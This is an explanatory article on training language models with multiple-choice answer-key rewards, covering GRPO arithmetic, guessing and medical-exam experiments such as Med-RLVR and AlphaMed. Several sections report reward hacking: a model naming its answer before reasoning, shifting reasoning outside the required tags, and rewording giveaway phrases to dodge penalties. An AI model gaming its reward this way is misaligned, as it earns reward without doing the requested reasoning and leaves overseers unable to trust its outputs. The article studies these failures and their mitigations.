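# Reinforcement learning from multiple-choice rewards: how it changes language models and how far the gains generalise

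## How a multiple-choice question becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from multiple-choice rewards trains large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on exam questions. The model reads a question with a list of possible answers, writes out some reasoning, and names one answer by its letter. A few lines of code compare that letter with the answer key and give a reward if they match. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely. This method doesn't show the model how to reason or grade the reasoning it writes.

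Research on the method often returns to two questions. The first is what happens to the model's reasoning when only the letter it chooses counts towards the reward. The reasoning may become longer and more careful, or it may shrink to little or nothing while accuracy keeps rising, which is called reasoning collapse. The second is whether a model that has learned to pass one exam also does better on another exam, in another subject, or on questions without answer options.

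Some vocabulary comes from exam writing. The stem is the text of the question, an option is any answer offered, and a distractor is a wrong option.

### Answer keys in place of human judges

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply finished texts, such as questions with answers or worked reasoning, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a score determines which of them the algorithm reinforces. "Base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. Only some base models have already been fine-tuned on instructions, which matters when judging what the reinforcement learning added.

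For several years the score came mainly from human preferences. People compared responses, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the request to explain opportunity cost as a case where something like this is unavoidable, because clarity and helpfulness have no answer key. When a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, however, a program can check its response against the correct answer, 77.

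*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on such checkable tasks. The paper describes a family of open models of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI. The team kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a fixed checking function, which gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that code can verify, and included no multiple-choice questions. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of grade-school mathematics, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped from 68.7% to 68.2%.

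The team originally planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert explains that this name would have been too narrow, because a checker can also verify tasks with many correct solutions, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Multiple-choice questions are a narrower case, with one correct answer that already appears in the prompt.

The idea predates the name. Lambert points to the self-taught reasoner (STaR) and related work from 2022 and 2023, which also used correct answers as a signal for training reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model, skipped SFT, and rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew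 steadily longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work. Much of the later research on exam questions tested whether the same would happen there.

### One question through one training step

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions from American medical licensing exams. In one example from the paper, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had a burning sensation on urination for a day. Her temperature is normal and the examination finds no tenderness over the kidneys. The model has to choose the best treatment from (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above. The answer marked correct is E.

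The trainer first puts the question into a prompt. Zhang and colleagues use a template adapted from DeepSeek's, which asks the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its answer between another.

The model then answers the question several times. It generates text partly at random, so the responses differ. One may weigh the options in turn, while another may settle on ampicillin in the second sentence. Each complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is a rollout. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the AlphaMed models on medical exams, using 64 questions per step with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. DeepSeek's team reached the same total with 32 questions and 16 rollouts each.

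Next, a program extracts the letter from an agreed place in the response, such as between the answer tags or, for AlphaMed, inside a "boxed" command from mathematical typesetting at the end. It searches only there, so an AlphaMed rollout that recommends nitrofurantoin in good clinical prose but never boxes the letter E receives no reward.

For AlphaMed, the accuracy reward was 1 if the boxed letter matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Many developers add a format reward, which depends only on the layout of the response. Guo and colleagues added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, to make the model put its reasoning inside the tags. Zhang and colleagues instead gave −1 for an invalid layout, 0 for a valid layout with the wrong letter, and 1 for a valid layout with the right letter.

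Format rewards make results harder to interpret. If a model often knows the answer but puts it in the wrong place, a few steps of training will fix the layout and raise the score without teaching the model any medicine. An early jump in reward is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the experimenters also report how often the untrained model failed on format alone.

Finally, the algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, making the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The trainer then moves on to the next batch of questions. AlphaMed's training ran for 300 such steps.

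### From rewards to an update

"Better" and "worse" need a standard of comparison. The most common algorithm in this field, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes it from the other rollouts on the same question. If a question has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

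that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative advantage pushes it down. Implementations limit how much a single update can change, and many add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

If two of eight rollouts on the pregnancy question choose E, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

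Both the Tülu 3 team and Zhang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO subtracts a baseline predicted by a second trained network, whereas GRPO, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), normalises rewards within the group.

The GRPO advantages change a good deal with the number of correct rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly what this does to the update. For rewards of 1 and 0, they proved, the update from one question is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast: the average direction that would favour the correct rollouts, minus the average direction that would favour the wrong ones. With eight rollouts their formulas give these values:

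| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Standard deviation (scale of the update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success gets a large advantage, but there is only one of it, so the question as a whole carries less weight than one on which the model is right half the time. A group that is all right or all wrong contributes nothing, because no rollout differs from the average. (The KL penalty, where there is one, still applies.)

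Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, which matters more for exam questions than for mathematics. If one of the two correct rollouts reasoned from the pregnancy and the site of the infection, while the other misread the case and chose E by luck, both get +1.73, and the misreading becomes more probable along with the letter. A reward for the correct option after flawed reasoning is a spurious reward, and how often it occurs depends on the number and quality of the distractors. It differs from a random reward, which some experimenters assign regardless of the answer to find out how much of an improvement depends on the answer key.

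### What guessing does to the signal

Suppose the model has no idea about the pregnancy question and picks a letter blindly. More generally, let $p$ be its chance of being right on any one rollout. Bay and Yearick give the probability that all $G$ rollouts agree, all right or all wrong, as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a blind guesser $p$ is simply one divided by the number of options. With eight rollouts the results are:

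| Options | Correct rollouts expected out of 8 | Chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 57% |

A model that knows nothing about a four-option exam will still produce a mix of right and wrong answers, and so be updated, on nine out of ten questions. For the six-option pregnancy question, the chance of this is 77%.

An open-ended question, which the model must answer in its own words, has no such floor. If the model never produces the right answer, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the question gives no update. Even a 1% chance of success per rollout yields a group with both right and wrong answers only about 8% of the time. Multiple-choice options help here because the model can sometimes guess correctly, so hard questions can still produce updates.

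Training on a lucky group makes E more probable on this question, since E is the right letter for every rollout. But if the letters were blind guesses, the reasoning before the Es is on average no better than the reasoning before the other letters. The model can therefore learn the answer to this question without learning anything it could use on the next patient.

A group also gives no training signal when the question is so easy that every rollout is correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the number of such questions kept increasing during training, leaving fewer useful ones in each batch. The system therefore discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. As the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, this requires extra generation, because the discarded questions have already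 used up their rollouts. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no signal at 44% for groups of eight.

Liu and colleagues track the problem with the effective query ratio, the share of questions in a batch whose rollouts are neither all correct nor all wrong. If a batch of 64 has 20 questions with only correct rollouts and 4 with only wrong ones, the ratio is 40/64, or about 63%. A falling ratio is a good indication that the model has learned what it can from the data set. A high ratio is harder to interpret on multiple-choice data, because blind guessing among four options would give 90%.

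### Why developers want exam questions, and why they distrust them

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, unlike the answers to most things people want to know. Exams help fill this gap because schools, universities and licensing boards have written multiple-choice questions on nearly everything. The *EXAMS* (2020) collection of high-school questions includes a Portuguese philosophy item on which statement is an example of a priori knowledge, and one from North Macedonia on which work does not belong to the fine arts (the answer is a poem). The benchmarks used to test models are similarly broad, with MMLU covering 57 subjects and SuperGPQA 285. Marking takes very little computation because it only compares two letters. Zhang and colleagues chose medical exams because they provide plenty of checkable answers outside mathematics and code.

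The distractors can be useful too. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that a distractor written by an expert captures a mistake people actually make. A model that chooses it gets zero reward for that specific mistake, which an open-ended question might never reveal.

Other developers have kept multiple-choice questions out of their training data to avoid reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning on the grounds that a model can reach a correct final answer through incorrect reasoning. For each remaining general question, they gave a model eight attempts to guess the answer without reasoning and removed the question if any guess was correct. Even with random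 guessing, this filter would have removed about 90% of four-option multiple-choice questions.

Besides guessing, a model can also improve its chance of reward by eliminating wrong options. Doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy, so a model that knows only this can rule out two of the six options in the example and raise its odds from one in six to one in four, without knowing how to treat the infection. If the distractors are poor, it may be able to rule out all of them.

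*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks with the questions removed, leaving only the answer options. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% of a set of grade-school science questions right. The reasoning the models wrote was often reasonable. Some of it relied on surface cues, such as picking a number because it looked "messy", but more of it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or tried to infer the missing question. In the successful cases where a model tried to reconstruct the science question, its reconstruction matched the original in meaning 83% of the time.

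Elimination is partly a loophole and partly what a student with incomplete knowledge should do. The experiment tested finished models and did not train any on exam questions, so it doesn't show how training affects this behaviour. A model that sometimes exploits the options at test time might do so far more often once it is rewarded each time this works.

Guo and colleagues describe how developers have responded to this problem. Some discard multiple-choice data or rewrite it as open-ended questions, and others train on it unchanged, several of them with only modest gains. Rewriting removes lucky guesses, but it also removes the distractors and can change the question's meaning. Guo and colleagues propose keeping the format and writing better distractors.

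### Comparing before and after

A rising reward during training shows only that the model is doing better on questions it has been practising. To learn more, experimenters need a comparison and a test on new questions. A common comparison is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of their model to reproduce the answers to the same medical questions. This copy answered directly, without reasoning, so comparing the two models shows what reinforcement learning added beyond exposure to the answer key.

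A trained model can be tested on new questions from the same source as its training questions (an in-distribution test) or from a different source (an out-of-distribution test). Zhang and colleagues used 1,273 questions held back from the same licensing-exam collection for the first, and 818 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark for the second.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for tests that differ from the training data to very different degrees. The MMLU-Pro questions come from a new source, but they are still about health and still offer lettered options, so any knack for handling options that the model picked up in training would help there too. A test in another subject differs more, and a test without options differs more still. Zhang and colleagues call multiple-choice answering a synthetic setting within medicine that falls short of free-text answers, written reports and conversation.

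## Medical exam questions and a 3-billion-parameter model: six stages of training

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether the longer, self-checking reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 would also emerge from training on medical exam questions. Their model, Med-RLVR, started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They chose the version without instruction tuning and gave it no examples of worked reasoning, so any orderly reasoning about patients would have to come from the rewards or from pre-training.

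The licensing-exam questions came from the MedQA collection, with 10,178 for training and 1,272 for checks during development. Zhang and colleagues used the original version, whose questions have more than four options, rather than the easier four-option version that many researchers use. Training ran for ten epochs (complete passes through the questions).

The reward is −1 for an invalid layout, 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the right one, so at the start of training the model can gain more by learning the layout than by learning medicine. On a five-option question, a blind guess in the valid layout earns 0.2 on average. Going from an invalid layout to blind guessing therefore raises the average reward by 1.2, while going from blind guessing to perfect accuracy adds only 0.8.

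### The six stages

Zhang and colleagues divided the training run into six stages and printed an example response from each.

In the first stage, format failure, the model wrote short, loosely organised prose without the required tags around its reasoning and answer. One question asked for the next step in treating a 27-year-old man who injects drugs. The model attributed his high blood sugar to drug use and methadone, noted that his laboratory values had improved after treatment, and recommended supportive therapy and monitoring. Such a response received a reward of −1 regardless of its medical merits. It still argued from findings to treatment, however, and Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen base models can already reason before any reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the reward reshapes reasoning than of reasoning appearing from nothing.

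In the verbose stage, which came next, the model learned the layout and became wordy. Given a question about a 61-year-old man with kidney trouble two weeks after a heart procedure, it summarised the symptoms, blood tests and biopsy, went through the options one at a time, and chose cholesterol embolisation.

Next came a concise stage, in which the responses kept the layout but got to the point faster. The example question asks which drug to add to aspirin for a 65-year-old man with acute chest pain, high blood pressure and asthma. In about 100 words, the model named the heart condition, recommended aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers, chose clopidogrel, and rejected each of the other four options in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues also use this response in their overview of the experiment to show a model that has become capable of reasoning. However, the model recommended beta-blockers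 and then rejected propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, without giving a reason. Propranolol can provoke asthma attacks, which is a good reason to reject it, but the response never mentions the asthma. A checker that compares only answer letters can't detect these flaws in the argument.

In the fourth stage, the thinking section shrank drastically because the model had started to give its answer first. In a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the entire reasoning was one sentence stating that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment. Other responses began by stating that the correct answer was C, then explained the choice. Zhang and colleagues count this as reward hacking, since the model receives the reward without reasoning first.

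Responses then grew longer again, but the reasoning moved outside the thinking tags. Asked about a woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, the model worked through the options before opening the tags, wrote only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" between them, and answered E. Zhang and colleagues class this as reward hacking too, though it seems the milder case. The model still wrote its analysis before answering, so the analysis could influence the answer. It ignored an instruction about where to put the analysis, which mainly affects people who rely on the tags to find it.

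In the last stage, the reasoning went back between the tags and became more concise, although some responses still showed reward hacking. The printed example is the same chest-pain question as in the concise stage, but the response has shrunk from about 100 words to about 35 and no longer discusses any option except clopidogrel. The model also bases the need for the drug partly on the patient's ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat), which is normal and irrelevant to the choice. One question can't establish a trend, but the change is in the same direction as the reasoning collapse that other experimenters later found with questions about people's beliefs.

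### Why naming the answer first pays

Zhang and colleagues knew of no similar behaviour in mathematics or coding. They suggest it may be specific to multiple-choice questions, because the options in the prompt leave so few possible answers.

Training rewards immediate answers more often on multiple-choice medical questions than on mathematics problems. In a mathematics problem, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model usually has to work through intermediate steps to produce it. A response that states a number straight away is nearly always wrong, so training makes such openings rarer. In a five-option medical question, a response that names an option straight away is right a fifth of the time by luck alone, and more often if the model has partly learned the fact. When the response is right, training reinforces all of it, including the opening words that state the answer.

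A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. If the answer comes in the first sentence, the explanation that follows can support it but will seldom change it. The eye-drops question mostly tests whether the model knows what ketotifen is for, so a page of reasoning might add nothing. Reasoning before answering matters more in a case that requires combining several findings, because the written steps could have changed the answer, but the reward is the same for both kinds of question.

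### Attempts to penalise it

Zhang and colleagues tried penalising responses that gave away the answer early, but the model switched to other wordings that also gave it away. They saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B, a model more than twice the size. When they penalised wrong answers instead of giving them a reward of 0, accuracy fell slightly and the model gave the answer away early more often. They suspected that a larger base model, or a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning, might help, but left both ideas for later work.

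Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, took up the problem with a more elaborate penalty. They scored each response as

$$R_{\text{total}} = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

where $R_{\text{binary}}$ is close to the original reward for letter and layout. To compute $P_{\text{answer}}$, a second network turns the thinking text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program compares this list with those for a set of giveaway phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, the similarity score becomes the penalty. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the thinking tags.

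They trained two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 MedQA questions, then tested them on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Compared with training without the penalties, training Qwen2.5 with them reduced its rate of reward hacking from 23% to 5% on MedQA and from 45% to 20% on MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3.2, the rate fell from 11% to 6% on MedQA but rose from 32% to 36% on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy also dropped from 20% to 15%.

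These results don't settle whether a penalty can stop a model from naming its answer first. Bin Tarek and Beheshti detected reward hacking with the same kind of phrase matching and word count that they used for the penalties, so they would miss a model that learned to give the answer away in unlisted words, as Med-RLVR did. In a further check with several thresholds, the rate of early answers was at most 1% even without the penalties. Nearly all of the improvement in that check came from a drop in text before the tags, from 13% of responses to 2%, and a word count can detect such text reliably.

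### No sign of self-checking

Zhang and colleagues found no responses in which the model stopped to check or revise its own reasoning, the behaviour that made DeepSeek-R1 famous. The reasoning also stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics and coding. They suggest that exam questions may need less reasoning. They mention two possible remedies, a penalty for very short reasoning and SFT on long worked examples before the reinforcement learning.

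Self-checking can still appear after responses shorten early in training. Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and also saw responses shorten at first, because the base model tended to mix program code into its answers and training quickly suppressed this. The responses then lengthened steadily and self-reflection appeared. That model was larger than Med-RLVR's and specialised in mathematics, so the contrast between the two results can't be attributed to the type of question alone.

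PPO is unlikely to explain the lack of self-checking. In the notes to *open-medical-r1*, a project listed on Ecosyste.ms, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues report that they used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models behaved much like Med-RLVR and didn't check their own work either. The team did see self-checking when they started from HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model already trained to reason, but they acknowledge that the behaviour may have come from that model. It also didn't come with better results. After training on about 1,000 questions or fewer, accuracy on MedQA was 55% to 56%, compared with 72% for the starting model.

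### How much of the gain came from the reward?

For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the SFT model for ten epochs too, and tried three learning rates. It scored about the same as Med-RLVR on the MedQA test questions, but about 8 percentage points lower on the health questions from MMLU-Pro. They conclude that SFT had probably relied on shortcuts that work only on MedQA, while reinforcement learning had produced reasoning that carries over to new questions.

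The gap is unlikely to be due to which questions were in the test. With 818 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.5 points, even if the two models' errors are unrelated, though this doesn't account for variation between training runs. It is harder to tell what caused the gap, because the models differed in two ways. Med-RLVR learned from rewards and wrote out its reasoning before answering the test questions, while the SFT model learned from answers and responded directly.

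Reasoning before answering can raise MMLU-Pro scores substantially without extra training. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of between 3.9 and 19.1 points over direct answers for five models. Those figures cover the whole benchmark, including mathematics and physics, where written steps probably help more than they do in medicine. Reasoning first could produce a gap of 8 points, but these figures don't establish that it produced this one.

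A later experiment from the same Microsoft group comes closer to an answer. In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on MedQA in several ways and used the same two tests. This model has 7 billion parameters, can also process images, and had already been instruction-tuned.

| Training on MedQA | Reasons before answering the test? | MedQA | MMLU-Pro health |
|---|---|---|---|
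| None | No | 49.3% | 43.7% |
| None | Yes | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| SFT on answers only | No | 57.6% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| SFT on written reasoning | Yes | 61.9% | 54.2% |

The results here follow the same pattern as those of Med-RLVR. Reinforcement learning and SFT on answers score the same on MedQA, but reinforcement learning is 6.4 points ahead on the MMLU-Pro health questions. The untrained model already scored 4.1 points higher on those questions when it reasoned first. Training then added 5.8 points to the version that reasoned and 3.5 points to the version that answered directly, a difference of 2.3 points. Nearly two thirds of the gap therefore existed before any training on MedQA. The proportion may well differ for a 3-billion-parameter base model, but reinforcement learning can't account for all 8 points in the original experiment. Testing Med-RLVR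 without reasoning would have helped to separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before answering.

The last row of the table suggests that SFT itself was not the weakness. When the training texts contained reasoning as well as answers, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on MedQA and about as well on the health questions. However, SFT had two advantages. The reasoning came from QwQ-32B, a much larger model, so the trained model learned from far more than an answer key. It also had help at test time. About 17% of its responses went on indefinitely, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at a set length and prompted the model to answer. Without that step, it scored 56.0% on MedQA and 49.0% on the health questions, both below reinforcement learning. *MedVLThinker*, a study of medical questions with and without images, reports that reinforcement learning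 consistently did better than SFT with written reasoning across six benchmarks. The wider dispute over the two methods depends partly on details like these.

Responses in this experiment averaged 111 words before reinforcement learning and 103 afterwards, compared with 950 after SFT on written reasoning. Accuracy on both tests still rose with reinforcement learning, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning.

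The MMLU-Pro health questions are also a fairly easy test of generalisation, because they are medical and multiple-choice too. All of them come from the older MMLU exam. Wang and colleagues removed the easiest questions and used GPT-4-Turbo to expand the choice from four options to as many as ten. The longer list may have put the SFT model at a particular disadvantage, because it was trained to answer with one of the first five or six letters, and the right answer on MMLU-Pro could be as late as J. Med-RLVR wasn't trained on the later letters either, but it could first settle on a treatment or diagnosis in words and then choose the matching letter.

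## Which exam questions teach: the AlphaMed experiments

In May 2025, three months after Med-RLVR, Liu and colleagues trained larger models on medical exams and tried to find out which questions were worth training on. They built their AlphaMed models from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The only reward was 0 or 1 for the boxed letter, with no reward for format. They used no SFT on medical texts and no reasoning copied from a stronger model.

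Liu and colleagues overstate the case a little when they present AlphaMed as the first medical model to show that reasoning can emerge purely from reinforcement learning. Both of its base models, unlike Med-RLVR's, were "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. AlphaMed therefore shows what the reward adds to a model that can already write an orderly answer.

### Six levels of difficulty

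To measure difficulty, Liu and colleagues had Llama answer each training question five times and sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. Questions with five correct answers went into level 1, those with four into level 2, and so on up to level 6, for questions with none. The levels measure how hard a question is for Llama, which may differ from how hard a doctor would find it.

Five attempts give only a rough measure of a question's difficulty. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get all five attempts wrong on about 24% of questions ($0.75^5$). Level 6 therefore mixes questions on which the model is consistently wrong with others on which it guessed and was unlucky. It probably also includes questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that knows the right answer would be marked wrong every time.

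Questions almost never reach level 1 by luck, since a blind guesser gets five out of five only about once in a thousand questions. But the model can still learn from these easy questions. If it has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, that question has a 59% chance of landing in level 1. Eight new rollouts on the same question will include at least one wrong answer 57% of the time, and the question then produces an update.

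### 1,200 questions from each of three sources

Liu and colleagues next trained the 8-billion-parameter model separately on 1,200 questions from each of three collections.

The first was MedQA, the source of Med-RLVR's questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled it from real and mock licensing exams. Many of its questions describe a patient at length, and the model has to pick out the relevant findings, identify the disease, and often take a further step, such as naming the mutation that causes it.

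The second collection, *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), draws on Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its questions are much shorter. The training questions come from mock and online practice tests, and the development and test questions come from the official exams.

In the third, PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a research article with the conclusion removed, then answers a question about the finding. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) had experts label 1,000 of these questions as yes, no or maybe, but produced the large training set automatically. A program turned article titles into questions and set the answer to "no" if the title contained a negation and "yes" otherwise. For example, a title stating that certain changes in a heart trace predict ventricular fibrillation became a question with the answer "yes".

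| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers in training | 4 | 4 | 2 (yes or no) |
| Average question length in tokens | 117 | 13 | 16, plus an abstract of 238 |
| Average test score after training on 1,200 questions | 58.96 | 57.41 | 55.71 |
| Average test score after doubling the questions | 59.88 | 58.76 | 55.58 |

The runs on 1,200 questions raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points on MedQA and by up to 8.8 points on MedXpertQA, a much harder exam with ten options per question. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (*MedXpertQA*, 2025) built it partly from the board exams that American specialists take.

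Doubling the data made far less difference. The average score rose by 0.92 points for MedQA and 1.35 for MedMCQA, and fell by 0.13 for PubMedQA. Chance could produce changes nearly this large. A single score on the 1,273-question MedQA test has a standard error of more than a point, although averaging over several tests reduces the noise.

So a small number of questions produced most of the gain. The final 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed trained on about 16 times as many and gained 17.5 points on MedQA, only 2 more than the best of the small runs. The facts in 1,200 exam questions cover too little of medicine to explain a 15-point rise on new questions. More likely, the model learned to make better use of knowledge it already had, or to handle this kind of exam better.

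### Why training on PubMedQA stalled

The run on PubMedQA stopped improving after about 20 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an early fall in the effective query ratio, which left the algorithm with fewer and fewer useful questions.

*AlphaMed* takes this way of tracking a run from *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), with which it shares two authors. *VL-Rethinker* trained a 72-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and the ratio fell from about 40% to under 20% within 256 updates. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports a fall from about 60% to under 40% for another image model. Some decline is normal as a model improves, but PubMedQA stands out because the decline came so soon and with so little improvement on the tests.

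At 64 questions per step, a pass through the 1,200 questions takes about 19 steps, so the stall came just as the model began its second pass. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the MedQA run went through its questions at the same rate and kept improving for longer.

Another possible explanation is that 92.8% of the answers in the artificial part of PubMedQA are "yes". A model can get nearly the full reward on such data by learning to answer "yes", whatever the abstract contains. As it does so, fewer groups of rollouts contain both answers. If each rollout has a 95% chance of answering "yes", only 34% of groups of eight will contain both, and at 99% the figure drops to 8%. Once all eight rollouts answer "yes", even a question whose correct answer is "no" can't correct the habit.

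Liu and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,200 PubMedQA questions had the answer "yes", so this is a guess. They could easily check it by counting how often the trained model answers "yes" on the expert-labelled questions, where "yes" is correct only 55% of the time. Some of those questions have the answer "maybe", which training on the artificial questions never rewards.

Some developers respond to a falling ratio by reusing old rollouts. Wang, Qu and colleagues store rollouts from groups with mixed results and use them to fill the gaps in later batches, choosing rollouts with large positive or negative advantages more often. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a similar method that also discards rollouts once they are too old.

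These methods could backfire on multiple-choice questions by training the model more often on lucky guesses. In a group of eight rollouts, the largest positive advantage goes to a rollout that is right when the other seven are wrong. A model guessing at random would get exactly one of eight rollouts right on 27% of four-option questions.

### Does the length of a question show how much it can teach?

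Liu and colleagues argue more broadly from the three runs that informative data drives the improvement in reasoning. They use question length as a measure of informativeness, and they write that longer questions tend to give a richer training signal, which makes training more stable and delays saturation.

This makes sense for MedQA and MedMCQA. A long case contains several findings to weigh, so one rollout may use a decisive detail that another leaves out, and the reward then reinforces the more careful reading. Careful reading helps much less with a 13-token question about a drug's side effect, which mostly tests recall.

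PubMedQA does not fit the claim that training on longer questions gives better results. MedMCQA has the shortest questions of the three datasets, yet training on it produced better results than training on PubMedQA. Without their abstracts, PubMedQA's questions average 16 tokens, slightly more than MedMCQA's 13. With the abstracts, they average about 254 tokens and are by far the longest of the three, against 117 for MedQA. Zuo and colleagues counted differently and found the same order, with averages of 328 for PubMedQA, 215 for MedQA and 54 for MedMCQA. These averages describe whole collections, and the samples of 1,200 may differ from them somewhat, but that difference is unlikely to make the claim hold if abstracts are counted.

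Three collections are also too few to isolate the effect of question length. PubMedQA differs from the other two in the number of possible answers, how evenly the correct answers are distributed, and how the questions were produced. It also tests the ability to read an abstract, while the other two mostly test medical knowledge. Any of these differences could explain why it came last. Comparing long and short MedQA questions of equal difficulty would be a better test. Without that comparison, the safer conclusion is that training on these 1,200 patient cases helped more than training on 1,200 automatically labelled yes-or-no questions.

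### Hard questions and a hard test

Liu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training questions. Including hard questions improved scores on MedXpertQA, but training only on hard questions led to lower scores on the other tests than training on a mixture of difficulties.

How Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA may help explain this. They had several AI models each attempt every candidate question four times, and removed any question that at least one model got right all four times. They also replaced weak distractors and increased the number of answer options to ten. MedXpertQA and AlphaMed's hardest levels therefore both consist of questions selected because models got them wrong.

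On such questions, a model's first answer is usually wrong, so the reward pushes the model away from it. This helps on MedXpertQA but hurts on an ordinary exam, where the first answer is usually right. Lucky guesses and errors in the answer key also have more influence when a model trains only on hard questions. Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They take the conflicting results mainly as a sign that existing medical tests are limited and that the field needs harder ones that demand more reasoning.

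For the final models, Liu and colleagues kept questions of every difficulty, whereas the Kimi Team removed those that a model could guess. The AlphaMed set contained all 10,178 MedQA training questions and an equal number from each of the six levels of MedMCQA, with nothing from PubMedQA. Liu and colleagues report 1,600 questions per level, but their total of 19,178 fits 1,500. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 questions each, or 19,200 in total, so the model saw each question about once and had little chance to memorise the answers.

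### What the final models gained

The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 58.72% to 76.19% on MedQA, which is in-distribution, and from 13.02% to 22.14% on MedXpertQA, which is out-of-distribution. MedXpertQA questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The model was about 3 points above that before training and 12 points above it afterwards. With 2,450 questions in MedXpertQA, the standard error of each score is below 1 point, so random variation in which questions were chosen can't explain the gain.

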